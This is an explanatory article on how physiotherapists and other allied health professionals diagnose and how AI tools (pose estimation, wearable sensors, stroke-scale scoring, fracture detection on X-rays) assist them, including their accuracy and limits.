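# Clinician-AI collaboration in physical therapy and allied health diagnosis

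## How physiotherapists and other allied health professionals reach a diagnosis

In clinician-AI collaboration, physiotherapists and other allied health professionals use artificial intelligence while they work out what is wrong with a patient. The software may measure how far a knee bends, mark a suspected fracture on an X-ray, propose a diagnosis from a written history or sort patients by urgency. Allied health professions are the regulated health professions other than medicine, nursing and dentistry. They usually include physiotherapists (physical therapists in the United States), radiographers, speech and language therapists, occupational therapists and podiatrists, though the list varies by country.

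Training and local law determine what each profession may diagnose. Speech and language therapists diagnose disorders of speech, language and swallowing, and podiatrists diagnose disorders of the foot and lower leg. Occupational therapists establish which daily activities a person cannot manage and why. Radiographers produce diagnostic images and, in some countries, also write the reports on them after further training. Physiotherapists deal mainly with musculoskeletal conditions (those of the muscles, joints and bones), and in many places a patient can see one without a doctor's referral. Nákity, Kasza and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of differential diagnostic skills of physiotherapists related to the cervical spine*, list Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and several US states among these places. Hungary, where they work, requires a referral in publicly funded care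 but not in private practice.

In 2014 the United Kingdom introduced first-contact physiotherapists, who see patients at the start of their care in place of a general practitioner (GP). The review *First Contact Physiotherapists (FCPs) Referral Practices to Rheumatology* reports that they assess, diagnose, treat and discharge people without medical oversight, and that musculoskeletal complaints make up 30% of GP consultations in England. No doctor has screened these patients, so the physiotherapist has to notice when back pain has a more serious cause.

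Physiotherapists and other allied health professionals may give a disease label, such as "osteoarthritis" or "torn ligament", or a functional diagnosis, which is a judgement of what the person cannot do and which impairments explain it. Two people with the same torn ligament can have different functional diagnoses. For example, one cannot land from a jump because the thigh muscle is weak, while the other limps because the knee will not straighten. The choice of exercises depends more on the functional diagnosis than on the label. Back pain often has no precise label. *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (Brun, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 85% of back pain cases are nonspecific, meaning that neither an identifiable disease nor an irritated nerve root accounts for the pain.

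### One knee, from history to reassessment

A footballer might come to a first-contact physiotherapist with a painful knee. She turned sharply with nobody near her, felt a pop, saw the knee swell within two hours and now feels it give way. *The diagnostic accuracy of clinical tests for anterior cruciate ligament tears* (Sokal, Norris and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar history as typical of a tear of this ligament, which stops the shin from sliding forward under the thigh, so the physiotherapist has a leading hypothesis before touching the knee.

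She also has to look for red flags, which are symptoms or signs that raise suspicion of serious disease, such as cancer, infection, fracture or compression of the spinal nerves. Heat and redness in the knee, along with fever, would point to an infected joint. The footballer has none of these.

Researchers have studied red flags most closely in back pain, where they are awkward to use. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* summarises a 2016 review of 16 back-pain guidelines, which counted 46 different flags. The diseases behind them are rare. *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses associated with care seeking* (Rhon, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.2 million adults who sought care for back pain in the US military health system. Within 90 days, 2.9% had received a red-flag diagnosis, or 1.5% excluding urinary infections and gynaecological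 conditions. Cancer was diagnosed in 0.5% of patients, vertebral fracture in 0.2%, and cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine, in 0.02%. The patients' average age was 35, so a clinic with older patients should expect higher rates. Yet in an online survey cited in the same paper, 68.2% of people with back pain reported at least one red flag. At these rates, a physiotherapist (or a program) that referred everyone with a flag would send two-thirds of patients to a doctor to find the few with serious disease, and would still miss those whose disease raises no flag.

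The physiotherapist therefore weighs the flags together and decides whether to treat the patient ("keep"), treat while a doctor also investigates ("keep and refer"), or send the patient to a doctor without treatment ("refer"). Janssen, Lackenbauer and colleagues (2024) use these terms in *The ability of Austrian registered physiotherapists to recognize serious pathology*.

The physiotherapist then does physical tests. For the Lachman test, the footballer lies on her back with her knee slightly bent while the physiotherapist steadies the thigh and pulls the shin forward. Too much movement suggests a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Researchers measure the accuracy of such a test by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way to establish the diagnosis. For this ligament, the reference standard is arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks into the joint with a camera,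 or a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. Sokal and colleagues estimated the Lachman test's sensitivity, the share of people with a tear whom it detects, at 81%, and its specificity, the share of people without a tear whom it clears, at 85%.

Those two figures describe the test. To get from them to this footballer, the physiotherapist needs a pre-test probability, which is how likely a tear was before she did the test, and a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of the condition. For a positive result the ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.81 / 0.15 = 5.4. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, here 0.19 / 0.85 = 0.22. The rule is then:

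post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% equals odds of 1. Suppose the footballer's account alone puts the probability of a tear at 50%. A positive Lachman test raises the odds from 1 to 5.4, a probability of 84%, and a negative test lowers the probability to 18%.

Décary, Fallaha and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic validity and triage concordance of a physiotherapist compared to physicians' diagnoses*, studied 179 knee patients, of whom 8, or roughly 5%, had a cruciate ligament injury as their main diagnosis. If the same test were used on a general group of knee patients like this one, a positive result would raise the odds of this injury from 0.053 to 0.28 (0.053 × 5.4), a probability of 22%. Nearly four in five positive results would therefore be false. An AI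 program with the same sensitivity and specificity would do no better with these patients.

The accuracy figures used in this calculation are less certain than the calculation itself. More than three weeks after the injury, the Lachman test's sensitivity falls to 70% and its specificity to 77%, which lowers the footballer's probability of a tear from 84% to 75%. Sokal and colleagues judged only two of the 24 studies they reviewed to be free of a risk of bias. Accuracy also varies with the examiner. In one of those studies, surgeons detected 86% of tears with the Lachman test and therapists detected 27%. A clinician also can't simply multiply in the likelihood ratio of every further test, because two tests that pull on the same ligament provide some of the same information.

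Some physiotherapists are not allowed to order scans or cannot get them quickly. When a scan is available, it is worth having if the result would change the next step, as it might for a footballer considering surgery. Scans show structures, and a damaged structure may have little to do with the patient's symptoms. Among the patients studied by Décary and colleagues, imaging showed 54 meniscal tears (tears of the cartilage pads in the knee), but the physicians named a meniscal injury as the main problem in only 36 patients. Patellofemoral pain, an ache around the kneecap, affected 45 patients but was not among the imaging diagnoses.

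The footballer leaves with a working diagnosis of a probable ligament tear and thigh muscles that do not control the knee, so it gives way when she turns. She starts strengthening exercises and goes for an MRI scan. Davenport (2006), in *Diagnosing pathology to decide the appropriateness of physical therapy*, holds that the physiotherapist faces the choice between treating, referring and doing both at every visit. If the knee fails to improve as expected, or a new symptom appears, the physiotherapist should revise her judgement.

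### How accurate physiotherapists are without AI

Judging whether an AI tool helps requires knowing how well clinicians diagnose without it, and much of the available evidence comes from written cases called vignettes. Nákity and colleagues gave 128 Hungarian physiotherapists eight vignettes about neck complaints. Two described musculoskeletal conditions and six described serious ones, including a fracture, spinal cord compression, a metastatic tumour and angina felt in the neck. For each case, the physiotherapists picked up to five actions from a list of 18. While 61.7% chose correctly in both musculoskeletal cases, only 22.7% did so in at least three of the six serious cases. The share who chose correctly in individual serious cases ranged from 62.5% for the fracture to 3.9% for the angina.

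The Hungarian researchers compared their musculoskeletal result with two earlier ones, 87.3% correct in a US survey by Jette, Ardleigh and colleagues (2006), *Decision-Making Ability of Physical Therapists*, and 42% in a Danish survey by Budtz, Rønn-Smidt and colleagues (2021), *Primary care physiotherapists ability to make correct management decisions*. The two earlier figures measure different things, so they don't show that American physiotherapists were twice as good as Danish ones. The American figure is the average share of cases that a participant got right, while the Danish figure is the share of participants who got all five cases right. Getting all five right is much harder, since someone with an 87% chance on each of five unrelated cases would do it only half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). About half of the Americans did get every case in a group right, and the average across the five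 Danish cases was 86%.

The table puts both measures side by side. The Danish and Hungarian averages are calculated from those studies' results for single cases.

| Study | Musculoskeletal cases, average correct | Musculoskeletal cases, all correct | Serious cases, average correct | Serious cases, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jette and colleagues, United States | 87% | about 50% | 79% | about 50% |
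| Budtz and colleagues, Denmark | 86% | 42% | 40% | 5% |
| Janssen and colleagues, Austria | 70.5% | 11.3% | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Nákity and colleagues, Hungary | 77% | 61.7% | 27% | under 1% |

Some of the remaining errors come from the answer key. One Danish case describes a woman with pain around the breastbone, and the keyed answer is a musculoskeletal problem that a physiotherapist may treat. Only 45% of the Danish respondents chose that answer, so no more than 45% could have had a perfect score. Janssen and colleagues gave the same 12 vignettes to 479 Austrian physiotherapists, and 81% of them sent this woman straight to a doctor. An emergency physician who had helped to check an earlier set of vignettes would also have done so, because her heart might be the cause. It is debatable whether such caution should be scored as an error.

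The Austrians were more likely than the Danes to refer in all 12 cases. They did worse on the musculoskeletal cases and better on the serious ones, as we would expect from a lower threshold for referral, regardless of skill. Austrian patients cannot see a physiotherapist without a doctor's referral, which may have shaped their physiotherapists' habit of referring. Anyone who sets the alarm threshold of an AI tool faces the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

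The gap on serious cases remains however the answers are scored, though the American, Danish and Hungarian surveys used different cases. Experience seems to matter, as 43% of Danish respondents with more than five years in practice got at least two of the three serious cases right, compared with 20% of those with less experience. A tool will look better when tested against newly qualified staff than against experienced staff.

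Another limitation of all four surveys is that they scored what the physiotherapist would do, which can be correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. A participant who mistakes an irritated nerve root in the neck for a muscle strain may still choose suitable exercises and be scored correct. Another may refer the man with angina out of general unease, without suspecting his heart. Physiotherapists also sometimes name the disease correctly but underestimate its urgency. Brun and colleagues recorded diagnosis and course of action separately. They had 127 physiotherapists, most of them in France, question three simulated patients with back pain and choose a course of action. The share who chose the one that experts preferred was 87.4% in the easy case, 46.5% in the medium one and 29.1% in the difficult one, where several diagnoses were about equally likely, so accuracy figures are hard to interpret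 without knowing how difficult the cases were.

With a real patient, unlike a written case, a physiotherapist can ask another question or examine the joint again. In the knee study by Décary and colleagues, a physiotherapist with one year of experience and no access to imaging agreed with physicians who had imaging in 92.2% of cases. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89. The physiotherapist's diagnosis agreed with imaging alone in 84.4% of cases. These figures are excellent, but the conditions were favourable: only one physiotherapist took part, everyone had agreed beforehand on how to perform and interpret the tests, and most patients had been in pain for over a year. In *Advanced practice physiotherapists can diagnose and triage patients with musculoskeletal disorders*, Lafrance, Vincent and colleagues (2023) pooled studies of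 physiotherapists in extended roles and found a kappa of 0.76 for diagnosis. Shoulders seem to be harder to diagnose. In *Inter-professional agreement and collaboration between extended scope physiotherapists and orthopaedic surgeons*, the two professions named the same primary diagnosis in 62% of cases, with a kappa of 0.51. Agreement rises to 79% if one ignores the order in which they ranked a patient's diagnoses.

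Agreement with a doctor does not prove a diagnosis correct, since both can be wrong. Checking diagnoses against surgery or a scan is a stricter test. The review *Advanced practice physiotherapy in patients with musculoskeletal disorders* includes a study of patients with knee injuries that used arthroscopy as the reference standard. Physiotherapists had a sensitivity of 68.1% and surgeons 90.7%. Décary and colleagues cite a comparison against MRI that was more favourable to physiotherapists, in which they were right in 74.5% of cases, orthopaedic surgeons in 80.8% and non-orthopaedic providers such as primary care physicians in 35.4%. For common joint problems, then, a trained physiotherapist comes fairly close to a specialist in diagnostic accuracy and may well do better than the GP the patient would otherwise have seen.

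There is little evidence from practice on how well physiotherapists detect rare serious disease. *First contact physiotherapists*, a review of the British role, describes a Swedish study in which GPs confirmed the serious conditions that physiotherapists had suspected, and patients who went back to their GP with the same problem turned out to have nothing serious. These findings are reassuring, but they leave out patients who sought care elsewhere. In the military data, about one back-pain patient in 6,500 had cauda equina syndrome. At that rate, a study would need an enormous number of patients to show how often physiotherapists miss it.

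### Three roles for an AI tool

An AI tool can have one of three roles in this process: measuring, suggesting, or deciding subject to review. In the first, a camera program measures that the footballer's injured knee bends 20 degrees less than the other, and the physiotherapist interprets the difference. In the second, the tool marks a possible fracture on an X-ray or lists likely diagnoses, and the clinician accepts or rejects them. In the third, the program sends the patient to self-care, a physiotherapist or an emergency department, and a person checks the decision afterwards or steps in when the program passes the case on. AI-run physiotherapy clinics come closest to this third role.

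The evidence needed for a program depends on its role. If it measures angles, its measurements should be compared with those from a more exact instrument. If it suggests diagnoses, it should be tested against a reference standard, on patients like those in the clinic that will use it, and compared with clinicians working unaided. If it makes decisions, the relevant figure is how many seriously ill patients it failed to send to a doctor, and the vignette results above suggest that physiotherapists themselves are not especially good at referring such patients. The role also affects who is responsible for a mistake under professional rules and the law. It can change without any change to the software. If busy staff act on every suggestion without looking at the patient's other findings, the program is in practice making the decisions.

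## Measuring movement with cameras and wearable sensors

To measure how far the footballer's knee bends, a physiotherapist can judge by eye or use a goniometer, a hand-held angle gauge whose two arms she lines up with the thigh and the shin. Judging by eye is quick but coarse. In *How do visual and smartphone camera-based shoulder ranges of motion compare?*, van den Hoorn, Lavaill and colleagues (2025) point out that clinicians who estimate shoulder movement by eye often do so in steps of 10 degrees, whereas the smallest change that matters to patients is between 3 and 12 degrees, depending on the movement. Camera programs and worn sensors give finer, though not necessarily more accurate, readings, and they record things the eye can't follow, such as how fast a joint moves in the middle of a step.

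### From video frames to a joint angle

Camera-based measurement starts with pose estimation, in which software locates a person's joints in video. Developers train the software on pictures with joints marked by hand. For each frame, it returns the coordinates of the hips, knees, ankles and other joints, usually with a confidence value for each. Lines between these points make one stick figure per frame, or 60 a second from a phone that records 60 frames a second.

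Any three of the points make an angle. For the knee, draw one arrow, u, from the knee to the hip and another, v, from the knee to the ankle. The angle θ between them is:

θ = arccos [ (u · v) / (|u| × |v|) ]

Here |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows, and u · v is the product of the arrows' horizontal parts plus the product of their vertical parts. Suppose the footballer stands side-on to the camera, with her hip at (300, 200), her knee at (320, 400) and her ankle at (250, 590), in pixels from the top left corner. Then u is (−20, −200), v is (−70, 190) and u · v is −36,600. The arrows are 201 and 202 pixels long, so θ is 154 degrees. A straight leg would give 180, so her knee is bent by 26 degrees.

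A small error in locating a joint changes the measured angle a good deal. If the software places the knee 10 pixels too far forward, about 2 centimetres on an adult leg filmed at this size, it measures the bend as 31 degrees.

One camera also records only a flat picture. When the leg turns towards the lens, the thigh and shin look shorter and the angle between them changes, even if the knee has not moved. A second camera solves much of this problem. OpenCap, a free system that a Stanford University team released in 2023, needs only two iPhones or iPads. *Validations and applications of markerless motion capture using OpenCap* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user first calibrates the cameras to give the software their positions, then films the movement from both angles. On a server, a neural network finds the joints in each video, and the software calculates each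 joint's position in space from the two views. A second neural network estimates where a laboratory would have placed markers on the skin. Finally, a program fits a jointed model skeleton to those points and calculates the joint angles from it. Scaling the skeleton requires the person to stand still and unaided for about five seconds, which some patients with poor balance cannot do.

The physiotherapist then needs something to compare the angle with. For the footballer, the obvious choice is her other knee. For a patient with problems on both sides, they can use norms from healthy people of a similar age or the patient's own earlier results.

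### Worn sensors

A wearable motion sensor contains a gyroscope, which measures how fast the sensor turns, and an accelerometer, which shows the direction of gravity when the sensor is at rest. Software adds up the turning speed over time to get the change in tilt. Small errors add up too, so the software keeps correcting the total against the direction of gravity. With one sensor on the thigh and another on the shin, the bend of the knee is the difference between the two tilts. Gravity can't be used to correct errors in rotation about a vertical axis, so many sensors use a compass for that, though nearby steel can disturb it.

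A phone contains the same motion sensors. *Development, Usability, and Feasibility of a Pain-Stratified Smartphone-Based Home Intervention System* describes an app for people with a frozen shoulder, who strap the phone to the wrist and raise the arm. The app's instruction videos include a warning not to shrug. A wrist sensor measures the tilt of the forearm regardless of the cause, so a raised shoulder blade or a leaning trunk can be mistaken for movement at the shoulder joint. Unlike cameras, worn sensors don't need a clear view of the patient, but someone has to put them on in the right place.

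### Accuracy against a laboratory or a goniometer

To test whether a tool measures an angle accurately, researchers record the same movement with the tool and with a trusted instrument. For camera systems, the trusted instrument is usually a laboratory system of infrared cameras that track reflective markers on the skin. The standard summary is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the two systems. Squaring gives large differences more weight. Çabuk, Ulupınar and colleagues (2025) report in *Can OpenCap deliver valid and reliable kinematic data for motion analysis?* that researchers often treat an error of up to 5 degrees as acceptable. *A comparison of lower extremity squat, lunge, and hip hinge kinematics* names misplaced markers and skin that slides over the bone as the laboratory system's two largest sources of error, so part of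 any disagreement may come from the reference.

The Stanford team's first test of OpenCap, on ten healthy adults, found errors of 2.0 to 10.2 degrees across the leg joints. Later reviews found a typical error of about 6 degrees, slightly above the usual limit. Çabuk and colleagues' average has a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 7.8 degrees, and none of the studies they reviewed had participants with an average age above 35. Zhang and colleagues found 51 studies that used OpenCap, but only 23 of them checked it against a reference system. One compared 53 patients with knee osteoarthritis with 30 healthy people and found larger errors in the patients.

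Researchers have tested other systems in similar ways. In *Concurrent Validation of a Multi-Camera Markerless Motion Capture System Against Inertial Sensors*, eight cameras and 17 worn sensors recorded ten healthy people as they reached for an object, then got up from a chair and walked. Van den Hoorn and colleagues recorded 17 adults with pain-free shoulders using three iPhones and had two shoulder surgeons estimate the same angles by eye.

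| Study | People | Movement | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çabuk and colleagues | 184, in 11 studies | Walking, running, squatting, jumping, cycling | Mostly marker-based laboratories | 5.9° on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13 or 14 studies per joint | Bending and straightening the leg joints | Mostly marker-based laboratories | Median 6.0° hip, 6.1° knee, 7.3° ankle |
| Osteoarthritis study in Zhang and colleagues | 53 patients, 30 healthy people | Walking towards and away from the cameras | Marker-based laboratory | Patients 6.0° and 8.1°, healthy people 4.7° and 6.7° |
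| *Concurrent Validation of a Multi-Camera Markerless Motion Capture System Against Inertial Sensors* | 10 healthy people | Reaching, rising from a chair and walking | 17 worn sensors | About 12° elbow, under 8° shoulder, hip and knee |
| van den Hoorn and colleagues | 16 of the 17 adults | Lifting and rotating the arm | Two surgeons' estimates | 3–4° near full sideways or forward lift, about 30° in one outward rotation |

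Cameras measure the timing of steps better than they measure angles. In *Validity of a Convolutional Neural Network-Based, Markerless Pose Estimation System*, a study of 16 people, the camera and the laboratory gave the same average step time, 0.576 seconds. They agreed only moderately on how symmetrically people walked. Symmetry depends on a small difference between left and right, so a slight error in either has a large effect. Almost everyone in the group also walked symmetrically, which left little variation for comparing the two systems. Molteni and Andreoni (2025), in *Comparing the Accuracy of Markerless Motion Analysis and Optoelectronic System*, included people with paralysis or weakness on one side or in both legs among their 20 subjects. The average error in walking speed was 0.16 metres per second, which they describe as very small, though it is more than a tenth of an ordinary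 walking pace.

Phone sensors have had mixed results when compared with the goniometer. Aljuhni, Aldarwish and Almutairi (2026), in *Criterion Validity and Inter-Method Reliability of a Smartphone Sensor-Based Application*, tested an app on the leg joints and confirmed its validity only for pointing the foot downwards. For most joints, however, the app gave comparable readings in person and over a video link, and the researchers suggest using it to track a patient's progress.

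### When an apparent improvement is real

A tool that always reads 6 degrees too high would fail a validity test but would still measure a patient's progress correctly, because subtracting one reading from another removes the error. Errors that vary from one session to the next do distort the measured progress.

Researchers estimate them by measuring people twice when nothing should have changed. The standard error of measurement is the typical scatter of readings around a person's true value. It leads to the minimal detectable change, the smallest difference between two measurements that is unlikely to be measurement error:

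minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The formula includes √2 because both readings contain error. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so a patient who has not changed would show a difference larger than the minimal detectable change only about one time in 20. With a standard error of 2.5 degrees, the minimal detectable change is 1.96 × 1.41 × 2.5, or about 6.9 degrees. If the footballer's knee bent to 110 degrees last month and bends to 115 today, the 5-degree gain may be error or real improvement, and two readings aren't enough to tell which.

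A standard error of 2.5 degrees is realistic even for good equipment. In *The inter-trial and inter-session reliability of Theia3D-derived markerless gait analysis*, Augustine, Foster and colleagues (2025) had 22 healthy adults walk in front of eight cameras on two days about a week apart. In loose clothing, knee bend varied by an average of 1.8 degrees between walks on the same day and 2.45 degrees across both days. If we treat the second figure as a standard error of measurement, the minimal detectable change is 6.8 degrees.

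Averaging several walks reduces only the part of the error that varies from walk to walk. On these figures, the day-to-day error is about 1.7 degrees (the square root of 2.45² − 1.79²), so averaging even an unlimited number of walks each day would lower the minimal detectable change only to about 4.6 degrees. A physiotherapist can do more by keeping the camera position, shoes and instructions the same, and by looking for a trend over several visits.

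For the shoulder, van den Hoorn and colleagues reported a smallest detectable difference of 4.4 to 7.9 degrees, depending on the movement and on which surgeon served as the comparison. Since a change as small as 3 degrees can matter to patients, some will notice an improvement that is too small for the phone to measure reliably.

### Scoring rehabilitation scales after a stroke

Therapists rate movement after a stroke on standard scales, the best known of which is the Fugl-Meyer assessment. Its arm section has 33 items, each scored from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 66. *Long-term electromyography-based virtual reality training for chronic upper-limb motor paralysis after stroke* breaks that total into 36 points for the arm, 10 for the wrist, 14 for the hand and 6 for coordination and speed, and cites an estimate that a change of about 5 points matters to patients. Another scale, the Action Research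 Arm Test, has 19 tasks, such as picking up a block or pouring water. For each task, a score of 0 means the patient can do no part of it, 1 means part of it, 2 means all of it but slowly or with difficulty, and 3 means normal movement.

Therapists don't always agree on these scores, which limits what we can expect of software. In the ten-patient pilot test for *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Japanese Translation of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment*, agreement was above 90% for most items and between 70% and 80% for some. Clinics have also worked from different manuals. In the *Standardized International Manual of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment of Motor Function After Stroke*, 14 experts try to fix this and ask new assessors to practise on patients under supervision.

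To build most scoring programs, developers record patients, turn the recordings into joint positions or sensor signals, and train a model to predict the score a therapist gave. They should then test the model on patients whose data was not used in training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) take this approach with wearable sensors in *Estimation of Fugl–Meyer Assessment Upper-Extremity Sub-Scores Using a Mixup-Augmented LSTM Autoencoder*. *Automated ARAT Scoring Using Multimodal Video Analysis* (2025) uses video from several angles and combines three models, one of which takes joint and object positions as input.

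Automated movement scores can agree very closely with therapists' scores. *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) reports on a program that scored 788 exercises by 88 stroke survivors on the Action Research Arm Test. It gave the right score in 94.2% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.93. When it scored the separate phases of a movement, such as reaching and grasping, accuracy fell to 81.3% and kappa to 0.73. The program also returns uncertain cases to a clinician, which is sensible, but returning more cases can raise its accuracy on the rest, so clinics need to know how many it returns. On tasks that experts found hard to score, the program always matched at least one expert. This is a weak test, because more answers count as a match when the experts disagree more.

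Some studies report a correlation instead. *Automated Quantification of Movement Qualities in the Human Upper Extremity After Stroke* reports a correlation of −0.93 between a wearable robot's score and the Fugl-Meyer score (negative because a high robot score means worse movement). Such a score ranks patients in nearly the same order as the therapist does. But a program that gave everyone 10 points too many would still have a perfect correlation, so a therapist can't use the correlation to judge whether an individual patient's score is right.

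General-purpose AI does much worse. *Vision-language models for human motion understanding* (Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues, 2026) tested open models that take in both video and text and had no special training for the task. The Fugl-Meyer items were tested on clips of 24 stroke patients and 4 healthy people. An earlier version of the study, *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), reports that the model received the same rating instructions as a trained expert and either reasoned its way to a score or answered yes-or-no questions. The model did not score any item reliably. Prompt wording also mattered a great deal. In an easier test, where the model had to name the activity in a video, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 77.5% after the researchers changed descriptions to match the model's vocabulary, such as by calling a comb a "small rectangular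 object". The study did not test commercial models, which may do better.

A program that reproduces therapists' scores has the same limits as the scoring scale. Unger, Lambercy and colleagues (2026), in *Markerless Motion Capture in Routine Clinical Upper Limb Assessments*, point out that two patients may both score 2 on the same task, one because the arm has too little range and the other because it moves slowly. They used three webcams to film 20 patients during routine arm tests at a Swiss clinic and calculated separate measures of range, speed and compensation, such as leaning forward to reach. One patient's measures kept improving after the therapist's score had reached its maximum.

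The measures separated scores of 0 or 1 from scores of 2 or 3 better than they separated 2 from 3. The researchers take this as a sign of validity, since therapists are least certain when choosing between 2 and 3. But the same pattern would appear if the cameras missed subtle differences. The researchers also excluded 130 of the 1,304 recorded tasks because a measurement was far out of line with others at the same score. A therapist using the system would have to decide what to do with such a reading during the visit.

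### Where the measurements break down

Joints that the camera can't see cause the largest errors. Pose estimation can infer a hidden joint's position from the rest of the body, so the stick figure may look complete when part of it is a guess. In a study of overhead squats that Zhang and colleagues include, the average error was 5.5 degrees for the lower body and 36.7 degrees for the upper body. In another, of ten men bending their spines, hidden body parts raised the error for forward and backward bending to 99 degrees. A therapist would at least notice errors that large.

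Rotation is harder to measure. In one of the shoulder tests by van den Hoorn and colleagues, people faced the phone with the elbow bent at a right angle and turned the forearm outwards. Beyond 45 degrees, the app's readings were about 30 degrees lower than the surgeons'. The app divides the forearm's apparent length from the front by its full length, which gives the sine of the angle. The sine changes more slowly at large angles, so the same error in length produces a larger error in the angle. If the forearm looks 10% too short, a true angle of 20 degrees comes out as 18, but a true angle of 60 comes out as 51. This would explain only part of the gap. The surgeons may also have been wrong, though they agreed with each other.

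The footballer's physiotherapist would face a different limit, because OpenCap's standard skeleton treats the knee as a hinge and cannot show the player's knee falling inwards when she lands. Therapists watch for this movement after a ligament injury. One group added it to the model, but Zhang and colleagues judged the resulting error too large for clinical use.

Loose clothing has been a concern with markerless systems from the start. *Applications and limitations of current markerless motion capture methods* explains that researchers tested these systems on people in tight clothes because laboratory markers need tight clothes or bare skin. Augustine and colleagues compared loose and tight clothes directly and found average differences of less than 2 degrees at every joint. However, the sideways tilt of the pelvis looked flatter in loose clothes. Physiotherapists use that tilt to spot weak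 hip muscles, so even a small average error could hide the sign they are looking for.

Clothes that cover the legs completely may be worse. In *Development of a Robust, Simple, and Affordable Human Gait Analysis System*, the hip error was 11.4 degrees in a saree or dhoti and 6.0 degrees in conventional clothes. The knee error was smaller in the saree or dhoti, which is hard to believe. The measurements were compared with published norms, so differences between people also counted as camera error. Hospital gowns are also a concern, and *Evaluating the Reliability and Consistency of Treadmill Gait Analysis* notes that clinics may not be able to control clothing as closely as its tests did.

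Walking aids affect both cameras and worn sensors. A frame can hide the legs from a camera, and a person who leans on a wheeled walker hardly moves their arms. *Accelerometers can correctly count orthopaedic patients' early post‐operative steps* reports that the two best devices miscounted steps by 8% or less on crutches, but by 33% and 42% with a rolling walker. A physiotherapist who relied on these counts could think a patient's activity level had changed when the patient had only switched from crutches to a walker.

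Many of these problems get worse when the software is trained mainly on healthy bodies. OpenCap's training data come mostly from able-bodied people, and its standard skeleton has typical adult proportions, which may not fit a child with cerebral palsy. *Diffusion models enable zero-shot pose estimation for lower-limb prosthetic users* reports that OpenPose, a widely used pose-estimation program, makes larger errors on artificial legs than on natural ones. Some researchers have tried to address this by asking healthy volunteers to imitate a limp. This tests whether the software can follow an unusual movement, but not whether it works for a patient who has a deformed joint, wears a brace or tires quickly.

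### Why an accurate angle is not yet a diagnosis

Suppose the program is right that the footballer's injured knee bends 20 degrees less than the other. The cause could be swelling, pain, fear of bending it, weak muscles or a torn piece of cartilage caught in the joint. These causes need different treatments, but the camera would show the same angle for each. The physiotherapist tells them apart by asking questions and bending the knee herself. If it bends further in her hands than when the footballer bends it alone, pain, fear or weakness becomes more likely. If it stops abruptly at the same point each time, she will suspect that something is blocking it.

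To count as a diagnostic test, the measurement would need a sensitivity and specificity for a particular condition. If 80% of people with a torn ligament had lost 20 degrees of knee bend, but so had 80% of people whose knees had swollen for other reasons, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. Finding the loss would then not change the probability of a tear, even with a more accurate camera.

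Some programs try to label movement directly. *Classifying simulated gait impairments using privacy-preserving explainable artificial intelligence* does this with phone videos of people imitating walking problems. Recognising a type of limp could help a physiotherapist describe it, but several conditions can produce the same limp, and a person can imitate it without having any of them.

Even without a label, someone has to interpret the data. For *Identifying Design Requirements for an Interactive Physiotherapy Dashboard With Decision Support*, Wolf, Morisse and Meister worked with four physiotherapists who treat musicians for pain and other problems caused by playing. In the planned service, specialists record the musician's movements and pass the results to a physiotherapist for further assessment. Wolf and colleagues note that interpreting such data takes expertise and time, and their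 requirements include showing it alongside the patient's other information. A violinist's raised shoulder may be causing her pain, a way of avoiding it or how she has always played, and the physiotherapist needs her history and an examination to decide which.

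## Reading X-rays and scans with AI

The footballer's MRI scan consists of several stacks of images, each image showing a thin slice of the knee. A radiologist looks through them for a ligament that is broken, swollen or missing, and software can now do the same. Other programs mark possible fractures on X-rays. They are most useful in emergency departments, where a doctor, nurse or physiotherapist often has to choose a treatment before a radiologist or reporting radiographer has seen the X-ray.

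### From labelled images to a score and a box

Developers train an image model on scans that people have already labelled, for example by whether a ligament is "torn" or "intact". Most of these models are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across the picture. The first filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones respond to combinations of these, such as a continuous dark band where the ligament should be. The network then gives the scan a score, which at the start of training is no better than a guess. After each batch of scans, the training program compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the filters to reduce the error slightly. Over many rounds, the scores for torn and intact ligaments move apart.

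The labels limit what the model can learn. If the people who labelled the X-rays overlooked a certain kind of fracture, the model learns to treat it as normal.

*Integration of Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Methods in Musculoskeletal Conditions* (Dhumale, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of AI output. Classification labels the whole image, object detection draws a box around the suspected abnormality, and segmentation traces its outline. RBfracture, a Danish program for detecting fractures, draws boxes, which the clinician sees next to the original X-ray in the hospital's usual image viewer.

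The box an AI program draws on an X-ray shows the clinician where to look, but it can mislead. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old woman who fell off her bicycle and broke both bones of the lower leg just below the knee. The program drew one box around the two fractures. Anyone who assumed one box meant one fracture would have missed the other.

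### Choosing a threshold

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a yes or a no. BoneView, a fracture-detection program from the French company Gleamer, uses two thresholds. According to Gurabi and colleagues, it returns "positive" for a score of 90% or more, "doubt" for 50% to 90% and "negative" below that.

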